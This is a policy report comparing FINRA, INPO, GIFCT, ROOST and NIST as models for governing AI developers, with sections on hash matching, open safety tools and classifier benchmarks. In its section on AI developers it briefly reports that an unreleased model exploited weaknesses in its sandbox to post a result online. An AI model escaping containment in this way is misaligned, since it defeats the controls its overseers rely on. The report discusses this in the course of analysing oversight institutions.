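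FINRA declined to say whether it had designated any firms, and told Rozen that the evaluation begun in June 2023 was still going on. A more favourable explanation for the missing labels is that firms avoided them. Lawyers for brokerages said their clients had dismissed brokers with bad records to stay below the thresholds, which was partly the rule's purpose. FINRA staff may also have discounted some events for good reasons that SLCG presumably couldn't see. Still, it would be surprising if this accounted for all 13 firms.

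FINRA has used the rule. In February 2026 it designated Reid & Rudiger, a small New York firm, and demanded a deposit of $133,000. A hearing officer upheld the decision on 29 June in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026). By then FINRA had expelled the firm for churning (trading excessively in customers' accounts to earn commissions). InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026) put the extra cost to clients in the millions of dollars and described the firm as "already dead in the water". The designation came too late to warn many people, and the deposit was small compared with the harm to clients.

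Spartan's deposit was much larger, at $1,851,000, but on 14 July a different hearing officer sent that case back for reconsideration. The officer noted that Rule 4111 does not mention the three-step method FINRA used to set the deposit or the committee that reviewed it.

Some brokerages had opposed publishing the label, and one critic called it a "scarlet letter" that could put small firms out of business. FINRA replied that publication would better protect investors and might make them more cautious with restricted firms. That is a reasonable answer, but publication can only protect a firm's customers if the label appears while the firm still has them.

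### Fines and repeat offenders

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. As a hypothetical example, suppose proper compliance costs a firm $4 million a year, and without it the firm expects a $6 million fine every three years. Not complying then saves $4 million a year and costs an average of $2 million. Complying would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $12 million or FINRA detected violations more often. According to *How good was 2025 for brokerages?* (Salinger, 2026), FINRA-registered firms made $115 billion in pretax profits in 2025, so the largest could afford higher fines.

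Kahn reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Whistleblowers have said that it does little about problem brokers at major firms. An outside review of FINRA's enforcement in 2026 instead recommended changes that experts said could give firms more transparency, more chances to defend themselves and easier credit for cooperation, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. Those reforms may be fair, but they don't address Bennett's complaint.

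In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015, and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. This suggests a weakness in Rule 4111's staff-cutting option, since a dismissed broker may move to another firm and offend again there.

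Some advisers leave FINRA's jurisdiction altogether. A 2021 academic study, cited in Financial Planning's *In FINRA's new crosshairs?*, found that advisers with misconduct records disproportionately end up selling under state insurance laws, where they can go undetected.

Researchers can't tell from any of this how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because every brokerage has to belong and there are no similar firms outside it for comparison. But they can measure repeat offending, because FINRA publishes the records.

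### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA's power to expel members is also the power most vulnerable to legal challenge. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA accuses of stealing over $54.5 million in customer funds, sued FINRA in October 2022. Alpine argues that FINRA exercises government power without the constitutional limits on government. For example, the Constitution prescribes how federal officers are appointed, and the president can usually remove them, but neither rule applies to FINRA's staff. Alpine also claims a right to a jury trial. FINRA's position is awkward because the Constitution mostly doesn't bind private companies, but few private companies have such power over people's livelihoods.

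Alpine won a significant point in November 2024, when a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA may not expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The court did not settle whether FINRA's structure is constitutional. FINRA said it remained confident in the self-regulatory model and would adapt its procedures.

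The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. The Trump administration had asked it to refuse, but on the narrow ground that a dispute over a preliminary order was a poor case for deciding such questions (Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*). In April 2026 District Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight counts and found that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, the jury claim (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). A firm would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court. Alpine said it would appeal (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

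The jury argument may be the more dangerous one for FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, had a right to a jury, so the SEC could not use its in-house judges to penalize him for fraud. In 2026 another federal appeals court ruled for FINRA and the SEC against Eric Smith, a firm owner who said FINRA had no authority over him because he had never registered. But the judges also raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Two more brokerages filed a constitutional challenge in Delaware in April 2026. For now FINRA keeps its powers, though the SEC reviews any expulsion before it takes effect.

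### How INPO works

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the crew there had worked out the problem in time, but nobody had passed a clear warning on to Three Mile Island.

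In October 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence. The operators founded INPO that December, and every US utility with a nuclear plant joined, though no law required it. INPO's board consists of industry executives, and members' dues fund its work.

INPO's first task was to make sure the next warning reached the plants that needed it. Its engineers read reports of equipment failures and mistakes from every plant, pick out the ones that could matter elsewhere, and send all operators a list of recommended changes. Later they check whether each plant has made the changes. INPO also accredits training programmes for reactor operators and other staff.

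INPO gets most of its influence from its inspections. About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some are INPO employees and others work at rival companies' plants, so the person watching a control room crew may run a similar control room elsewhere. The team follows maintenance jobs, interviews staff and compares what it sees with INPO's written standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

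INPO gives the ratings to the utility's chief executive but does not publish them. At a yearly meeting, the industry's chief executives learn how one another's plants have done. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the most detailed study of INPO, describes this as a powerful form of peer pressure. An executive whose plant is rated poorly faces peers who know about the rating and have their own reasons to want the plant's problems fixed.

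Utilities also have a financial reason to do well in INPO's inspections. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can raise a utility's costs even if the public never hears of it.

Rees concluded that INPO's private pressure depends on the background power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. The order of events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports this. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors to close after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the directors of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and blamed its senior management.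 The company's top executives left in early 1988.

In 1990 a federal appeals court held that endorsing INPO's accreditation did not satisfy the NRC's legal duty to regulate training, and the NRC issued a binding rule in 1993. In 1992 the same court let the NRC withhold some safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because disclosure might stop INPO from supplying more.

### What happened to plant safety

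Most measures improved a great deal after 1979. Reactors shut down automatically when instruments detect a dangerous condition, and the typical US reactor did this about seven times a year in 1980 but fewer than twice by 1990. Workers' total radiation dose per reactor fell by more than half over the same decade. No US commercial reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. Plants also ran more of the time. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

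It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. After the accident, the NRC imposed many new requirements and expanded its use of inspectors based permanently at plants. Both changes applied to every reactor and came in the same few years as INPO's first inspections. Rees gave INPO much of the credit, but his evidence came largely from interviews and documents and can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

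Ownership explains part of the later improvement in output. From the late 1990s, many states stopped guaranteeing that utilities would recover their costs, and a few large companies bought up reactors. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associated these changes with a 10% rise in operating performance. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not get worse at plants whose ownership changed, and may have improved on some measures. But most of the fall in automatic shutdowns came before these changes. INPO and the NRC are the most likely causes of that earlier fall, and each probably made the other more effective.

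In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's teams had visited the plant repeatedly while the corrosion was developing but missed it.

Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that inspections and sanctions matter. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, US chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a programme of shared safety principles. In its early years it had no outside inspections and did not expel members that fell short. Some companies did not join, which gave researchers the comparison group they lack for FINRA and INPO. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members.

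### Why one firm's accident matters to the others

Rees took his title from a saying in the nuclear industry that its companies are hostages of each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC paused new operating licences, and the station's other reactor, which was undamaged, stayed closed until 1985. Operators elsewhere faced costly new requirements although they had done nothing wrong. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner in the country can also owe more than $150 million per reactor if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

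An example with invented numbers shows the effect on incentives. Suppose there are 50 operators, and an accident at one costs it $2 billion and each of the others $200 million. A $5 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident at one operator by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth only $2 million to the operator (0.001 × $2 billion), so it refuses. The precaution is also worth $9.8 million in total to the other 49, so they have good reason to make the operator pay for it. But each of them gains only $0.2 million, too little to justify a campaign. They need a common body to put pressure on the operator for them, which is roughly INPO's function.

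When a brokerage cheats its customers, other brokerages may suffer a little from public distrust, but they can also pick up those customers. Brokerages therefore usually have much less reason than nuclear plant operators to report or correct one another, so FINRA needs compulsory membership and formal penalties to get results.

| | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | Voluntary in law, but the industry's insurer requires it |
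| Size | Nearly 3,400 firms in 2024 | A few dozen operators at most |
| Secrecy | Publishes disciplinary records | Keeps plant ratings private |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Peer pressure, higher premiums, letters to directors |
| Harm to others from one firm's failure | Usually small | Severe |
| Federal agency | SEC | NRC |

The difference in shared exposure also affects how much harm secrecy does. An INPO member can admit a mistake to the others without the press reporting it, and those who hear about it have an interest in making sure it doesn't happen again. If FINRA kept its findings secret, the customers who most need them wouldn't see them. Secrecy does some harm even at INPO, because outsiders can't check whether a good rating is deserved.

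### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

AI developers look more like INPO's members than FINRA's in number, since only a handful of companies build frontier models, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. But not all of them would join an American body, which has no power over a company that doesn't need to join. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released a model in July 2026 that Kahn reported almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule covering every model sold in the United States would apply to foreign companies that wanted American users, but not to a model that another government built for its own use.

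It is more doubtful that AI companies share exposure to one another's failures. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring new laws and public anger on all of them, much as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. Smaller incidents don't seem to have that effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, a sealed test environment, so that it could post a result online. OpenAI paused its own deployment of the model, and Google released three new models the same week. When a rival's delay is a chance to win customers, a company has less interest in the rival's safety than nuclear operators have in one another's, and it may even gain from the rival's minor failures.

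Competition also makes it harder to share methods. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by showing its procedures to one in Georgia. In its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling but recognised that oil companies' rivalry and trade secrets would be an obstacle. AI companies compete at least as directly as oil companies do. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange jailbreaks and security flaws suggests they will share information about threats, but letting a competitor's engineers watch a model being trained would be a much bigger step.

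Another advantage for nuclear operators was that safety and profit often went together. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity, so fixing the cause improves both safety and income. Some AI safety work is also profitable, since customers don't want an assistant that leaks their email, but testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mostly costs money and delays a release.

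AI also largely lacks the enforcement powers that back both bodies. The Trump administration has repeatedly said it doesn't want to license AI, so an American industry body could not count on an agency like the NRC to shut down a model when private pressure failed. The 2026 proposals to copy FINRA for AI would put the SEC or another authority behind the body, but expulsion would mean little until membership became compulsory. Insurance could supply some pressure sooner. Developers could set up a mutual insurer, like the nuclear industry's, that charges more to companies that do badly in inspections, though the insurer would first need ratings it could trust.

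An AI standards body would have difficulty finding inspectors from the start. INPO can borrow experienced engineers from other utilities because they learn little that would help their employers compete. A researcher on loan from a rival AI company, however, might learn how to build a better model. An AI body would therefore need its own permanent inspectors, probably with limits on how soon they could join a developer, and would have to pay enough to compete with the companies for them.

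## GIFCT and ROOST, shared tools against online abuse

Social media companies compete about as hard as AI developers do, yet some have shared safety tools for years without inspecting or punishing one another. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database that helps its members recognise terrorist images and videos that another member has already found. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a newer non-profit that gives away software for finding and reviewing abuse. Among AI companies, Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 and OpenAI helped found ROOST.

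### How hash matching works

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Moderators could not have watched that many copies, so companies block them using hashes, short strings of digits that identify a file.

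Suppose a moderator at YouTube finds an Islamic State execution video. YouTube's software uses a fixed formula to compute a hash of the file. YouTube adds the hash to the shared database with a label such as "glorification of terrorist acts", but doesn't share the video itself. If somebody later uploads the same video to Dropbox, Dropbox computes a hash with the same formula and finds the match. According to GIFCT (2025), each member decides under its own rules what to do with a match, so Dropbox could block the file, ask a moderator to review it or leave it up.

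An exact hash, such as SHA-256, changes completely if a single pixel changes. Two different files practically never share one, so false matches are very rare. But exact hashes miss altered copies, even a video re-saved at slightly lower quality. Facebook counted more than 800 visibly different versions of the Christchurch video, and an exact hash of the original would have caught none of the edited ones.

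A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. Meta's PDQ, for example, shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 by 64 grey squares and measures the strength of 256 broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 places, and Meta suggests treating two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer. A re-saved copy normally falls within that limit, but a heavily cropped one may not. Perceptual hashes can also produce false matches. Two posters with the same layout but different words may match, even if one condemns what the other praises.

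The choice of cut-off therefore involves a trade-off between missed copies and wrong matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives 500 million uploads a day and 2,000 of them are copies of listed items. With a strict cut-off, its software catches 1,600 of the copies and wrongly matches one upload in 10 million, or 50 a day. A looser cut-off catches 1,900 copies but wrongly matches one upload in 500,000, or 1,000 a day. Catching the extra 300 copies adds 950 wrong matches, so the platform would want moderators to review matches before it removed anything.

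Neither kind of hash records context. A news report or a human rights archive may contain the same footage as the propaganda, and will match it. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative with its own hash list, notes that context often determines whether material breaks a platform's rules or the law. Hashing also detects only material that someone has already identified. An AI image generator can produce a new propaganda poster that matches nothing on the list, and a reworded jailbreak would get past a list of known jailbreaks in the same way.

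### Who runs GIFCT and its database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 under pressure from the US and European governments, according to Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024). It grew from the EU Internet Forum, where companies met European officials, and from a hash database the industry already shared (GIFCT's *Who We Are*). After the Christchurch attack, the companies turned GIFCT into an independent non-profit with its own staff.

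GIFCT had 39 member platforms at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). To join, a company must publicly ban terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to the UN's human rights principles for business. It must also be open to new technical tools and support civil society groups that work against extremism. GIFCT's staff offer applicants free help to meet these conditions. Three platforms that worked with them in 2025 published a transparency report for the first time, so the entry rules seem to change what some companies do.

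The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, but the number of separate items is much smaller. A year earlier, 2.3 million hashes represented about 408,000 items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 documents. Edited copies and different hashing formulas probably account for most of the difference. When GIFCT had 33 members, it listed 24 as connected to the database or in the process of connecting. Most of the others may have little use for the database, since it mainly helps services where users post pictures and videos.

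GIFCT also alerts its members when an attacker or an accomplice may be spreading footage of an attack. It did this seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, but the figures may not be comparable because it changed the procedure in between.

Governments and civil society only advise GIFCT. In early 2025 its advisory committee had 10 members from civil society, eight from governments and two from international organisations, according to GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). The board may ignore the committee's advice if it gives reasons. The board consists of member companies, and only the founders had seats until 2026, when Discord and Twitch joined after an election among the members.

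### Objections to the database

The most basic objection is that nobody outside the companies checks the entries. GIFCT stores no original images or videos, and hashes are extremely hard to turn back into pictures, so even GIFCT's staff can't look at an entry and judge whether it belongs. The company that added the entry has the original but deletes it after a period set by its own policy and privacy law. Members can record whether they agree with one another's entries, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any of this feedback.

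This matters more because whether a video glorifies an attack or documents it is often open to argument, and about three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour were there for glorifying terrorism. Only 5% were for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that keeps a hash list of child sexual abuse images, has a person view and grade every image (IWF's *All-time hash data*). Its task is easier in one respect, because such images are illegal almost regardless of context.

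A single mistake can also remove many people's posts. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to an internal hash list, and its software then took down other people's copies. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed on the list until the case reached the Board. In a shared database, the same mistake would reach other companies, whose moderators might never have seen the original. Each GIFCT member decides for itself how to handle a match, but small platforms have the fewest moderators and so the strongest reason to block every match automatically.

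In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Evelyn Douek (2020) worried that governments could informally pressure companies to remove lawful speech. A court might refuse to order the removal, but a company that fears new regulation might agree to it. When companies pool their decisions, a post can disappear from several platforms at once, and its author may never learn that a government was involved. GIFCT's origins make this more than a theoretical concern, although they don't prove that any government has put entries in the database.

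The first version of the database reduced this risk by covering only groups on a UN sanctions list, which gave companies a public standard to point to. But the list covered al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their associates, so the material in the database was mostly Islamist. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that the Christchurch attacker's manifesto didn't qualify. That July it announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and material from groups such as the Proud Boys, drawing on lists from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Culliford, 2021). It now uses categories of behaviour as well as the UN list. The wider rules are fairer to Muslims, but they leave more to each company's discretion.

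GIFCT has made other reforms. GIFCT (2022) reported that its staff had taken over management of the database from the member companies, and that it would publish its procedures for dealing with inaccuracies. In 2024, a working group led by researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium, recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent (GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*). Members have also removed hashes they no longer considered necessary. The election of Discord and Twitch followed a recommendation in a human rights assessment that GIFCT published more than four years earlier, in 2021.

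Outsiders can now learn a lot about the types of material in the database, but they still can't examine a sample of it. A small sample would be enough. If companies kept the originals of 1,000 randomly chosen entries for cleared auditors, and the auditors found 20 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%, or between 24,000 and 72,000 wrong hashes. Privacy law may make it hard to keep the originals for long, but auditors could check new entries within weeks.

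GIFCT also has little power over its own members. In *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, New Public noted that members fund GIFCT and worried that a company could use its membership as an excuse for doing little else. By August 2024, some members thought X's seat on the board was damaging GIFCT's credibility, according to BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*. X, formerly Twitter, had cut back its moderation after Elon Musk bought it. In 2025 it left GIFCT, saying it would focus on its internal safety work. X lost only its access to the shared tools, whereas a brokerage can't leave FINRA and keep trading with the public.

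Regulators can provide some of the compulsion that these bodies lack. In May 2026 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent (Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026). It suggested using a database such as StopNCII, and expected the change to take effect that autumn if Parliament agreed. Such a recommendation will increase uptake, but it also makes any errors in the database the regulator names more harmful.

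### ROOST's free software

ROOST shares software rather than judgements about particular files, so each platform keeps its own rules. Its founders wanted to spare companies from each building the same safety tools from scratch. Companies that buy tools instead risk losing access to them. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, which sold anti-abuse software to other platforms, and almost immediately cut off its customers, including Discord, a chat service popular with gamers.

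Discord, Google, OpenAI, the games company Roblox and several philanthropies launched ROOST at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The philanthropies included the Knight Foundation and organisations funded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. ROOST had $28 million in initial funding, according to its president, François, in *Launching ROOST*. The French government hosted the summit and made ROOST one of its official outcomes, but François listed no government among the founding or launch partners. She also stressed that ROOST is not a corporate membership organisation. Companies still have considerable influence, since the chair of its board works for Discord. Three new directors joined in 2026, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

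Discord also donated ROOST's first major tool, Osprey, which checks events such as logins, new accounts and posts against rules that a safety team writes. Bluesky, a social network, used a rule of about 20 lines against accounts that advertised T-shirts. The rule labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain (ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, 2026). An analyst can write such a rule without waiting for an engineer. Discord spent months separating Osprey from its internal systems before anyone else could run it. It has since adopted the public version, according to Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, so it has a direct interest in maintaining the shared code.

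ROOST's other main tool, Coop, handles content that needs a person's decision. It puts a flagged post in the right moderator's queue, shows the relevant history and records the decision. It can also send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which US law requires platforms to notify. ROOST acquired the original software from a company called Cove, then released an early version in February 2026 and Coop 1.0 on 9 June. At that point Coop and Osprey still ran separately, so a moderator in Coop couldn't see what Osprey had flagged (ROOST's *Coop 1.0*).

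According to *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025), some of the most urgently needed open-source tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable at the end of 2025. On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced independent research into how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. This research is overdue, since platforms have used such tools for well over a decade.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy

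ROOST also helped OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies text under rules the user supplies. OpenAI published it on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Anyone may download, use and change it. ROOST worked out what developers needed, tested the model and wrote instructions for it.

A company builds an ordinary safety classifier by labeling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and training a model to tell them apart. The classifier never receives the written policy, so changing a rule usually means retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy with each text, writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Suppose a gaming forum bans posts that sell cheating software but allows complaints about cheats. Its moderators write these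 rules in a document and submit it with each post. If they later decide to allow cheats for single-player games, they add a sentence to the document, and the model applies the new rule to the next post.

The method came from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The scores below are from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

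| Model | OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before the extra training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

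Scores on the internal test are low partly because the marking is strict. A model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and one wrong verdict made the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right 47% of the time. The other two columns show F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking texts that the model flags.

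The extra training added 12 to 14 points on OpenAI's internal test but only about 2.5 to 4 on the two public sets, possibly because the training resembled OpenAI's policies. If so, the model would perform less well with other platforms' policies. Outsiders can't run the internal test to check this, but any platform can try the model on a few hundred posts that its moderators have already judged.

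OpenAI acknowledged two main limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and the model takes too much time and computing power to run on everything that users post. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that need closer reading. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing power in some of its launches. The model's written reasoning can also contain invented statements, including about the policy, so a moderator shouldn't take it as a reliable explanation. OpenAI tested the model in 14 languages, but only on ordinary question answering, which reveals little about how well it would moderate posts in Yoruba or Bengali.

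Smaller models have since become available through ROOST. Musubi's PolicyLM also takes a policy as input, but it has 1.7 billion parameters, about a twelfth as many as the smaller OpenAI model. It scores a text in several categories in one pass. Mistral's Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. These models should make it cheaper for small platforms to check more of what users post.

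### Who uses ROOST's tools

Bluesky provides the best evidence that platforms are adopting Osprey. By February 2026, Osprey was processing more than 45 million events and taking more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day there, or about one action for every 450 events. Bluesky initially estimated that it would spend about 70% less on storing data than with its previous systems. Discord runs Osprey on a far larger scale, and Matrix, an open messaging network, also uses it (ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*).

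All three were founding or launch partners of ROOST, so they had reasons to use its software beyond its quality. Google, OpenAI and Roblox also helped to found ROOST, but it doesn't list them as users of Osprey. Large companies may prefer their internal systems, and organisations often endorse shared tools without adopting them. Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team, was not a launch partner, so its use of Coop is stronger evidence of the software's quality. ROOST reported that Coop had caught previously undetected threats there, and Kyodo's chief executive said it had transformed how the company protects people, especially children. Another Coop user estimated that it had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, but ROOST did not name the company, so others can't check the figure.

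Contributing code shows a different kind of commitment because it takes time. Shen thanked 10 first-time contributors and nine returning ones in *Osprey 1.1.0*, the announcement of the summer 2026 release. At least two of the returning contributors appear to be ROOST staff. On GitHub, 437 people had bookmarked Osprey by June 2026 and 47 had made copies to work on. Coop had only 56 bookmarks but 31 copies. These communities are small, but respectable for tools that only safety teams need. The companies Musubi and Zentropi have also built commercial services around Coop or connected their products to it, which could help platforms with no engineers to spare.

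### Heartbleed and the cost of maintenance

When many platforms run the same code, one bug can expose all of them. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites use to encrypt their connections. Two computers can keep an encrypted connection open by exchanging small messages called heartbeats. One computer sends a few characters and states how many there are, and the other sends them back. OpenSSL did not check the stated number, so an attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret key.

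On 7 April 2014, OpenSSL's developers released a fix for a flaw that had been in published versions for two years. Netcraft, an internet research firm, estimated that the flaw affected about half a million trusted websites, and thieves used it to take some 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. The developer who reviewed the faulty code had missed the error. Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's finances, said the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time worker. Companies with billions in revenue depended on the software, but each had an incentive to let the others pay for it.

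The bill looked small after Heartbleed. Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and about a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other neglected projects. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (James Walden, 2020) found that OpenSSL improved greatly. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many code changes a month, had made the code much less complex and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden studied only one project, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the sudden attention, but two paid developers must have helped.

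Walden also concluded that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody is looking for them. The same caution applies to GIFCT's feedback figures. Members who comment on hashes nearly always agree with them, but 98% of hashes have no comments.

The money did not reach every project that needed it. Log4j's maintainers were still volunteers when its flaw was disclosed in December 2021, more than seven years after Heartbleed. Google and Microsoft then put $5 million into a new fund, Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work at widely used projects. It began with $300,000 for Node.js, a tool for running web applications. In 2022 the Open Source Security Foundation, which had taken over from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, proposed a plan costing about $150 million over two years, toward which companies initially pledged $30 million.

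In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. It had one overworked, unpaid maintainer. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust by sending in useful fixes, then used that trust to insert the backdoor. Freund discovered it only because he wondered why his logins were taking half a second longer than usual. The industry funds had made OpenSSL much safer, but an attacker could still look for an important project that the funds had overlooked.

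Governments have also started to fund open-source software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, has financed work on Log4j. ROOST employs staff to maintain Osprey and Coop, so it is much better off than OpenSSL was in 2014. But it gives its tools away, and platforms will depend on them long after the initial $28 million is spent.

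## NIST and its AI consortium in the United States

NIST is the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It keeps the country's official time and sells peanut butter of precisely known composition, which food laboratories use to check their instruments. Like ROOST, it gives away its AI tools and guidance, but federal taxpayers pay for the work. It can't require companies to follow the guidance.

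NIST usually starts work on guidance by asking the public for information. It then holds workshops, publishes a draft, collects comments and revises the text. Anyone can comment, but nobody outside the agency gets a vote. NIST can therefore finish sooner than a standards committee, which has to reach general agreement. However, companies that dislike the result may feel less bound by it.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

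NIST's best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress ordered it in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST published the first version two years later, after two full drafts and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST (2024) described it as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

The framework divides the management of risk into four functions. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection:

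| Function | Aim | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Give people clear responsibilities and rules | Put a named doctor in charge and give nurses a way to report problems |
| Map | Understand the setting and what could go wrong | Note that the developer trained the model on adults, while the hospital also treats children |
| Measure | Test for those risks | Count missed cases and false alarms, separately for adults and children |
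| Manage | Decide what to do about the results | Use the model only on adult wards and prepare for failures |

The framework lists 72 more specific outcomes under these functions. One of them, Manage 2.4, calls for a way to override or switch off a system that isn't performing as intended, and for people who know that doing so is their job. The hospital could let the senior nurse on each shift turn off the warnings, set a trigger such as three missed cases in a week, and keep its old paper checklist ready. NIST's online Playbook, a companion to the framework, suggests reviewing such triggers and backup plans regularly.

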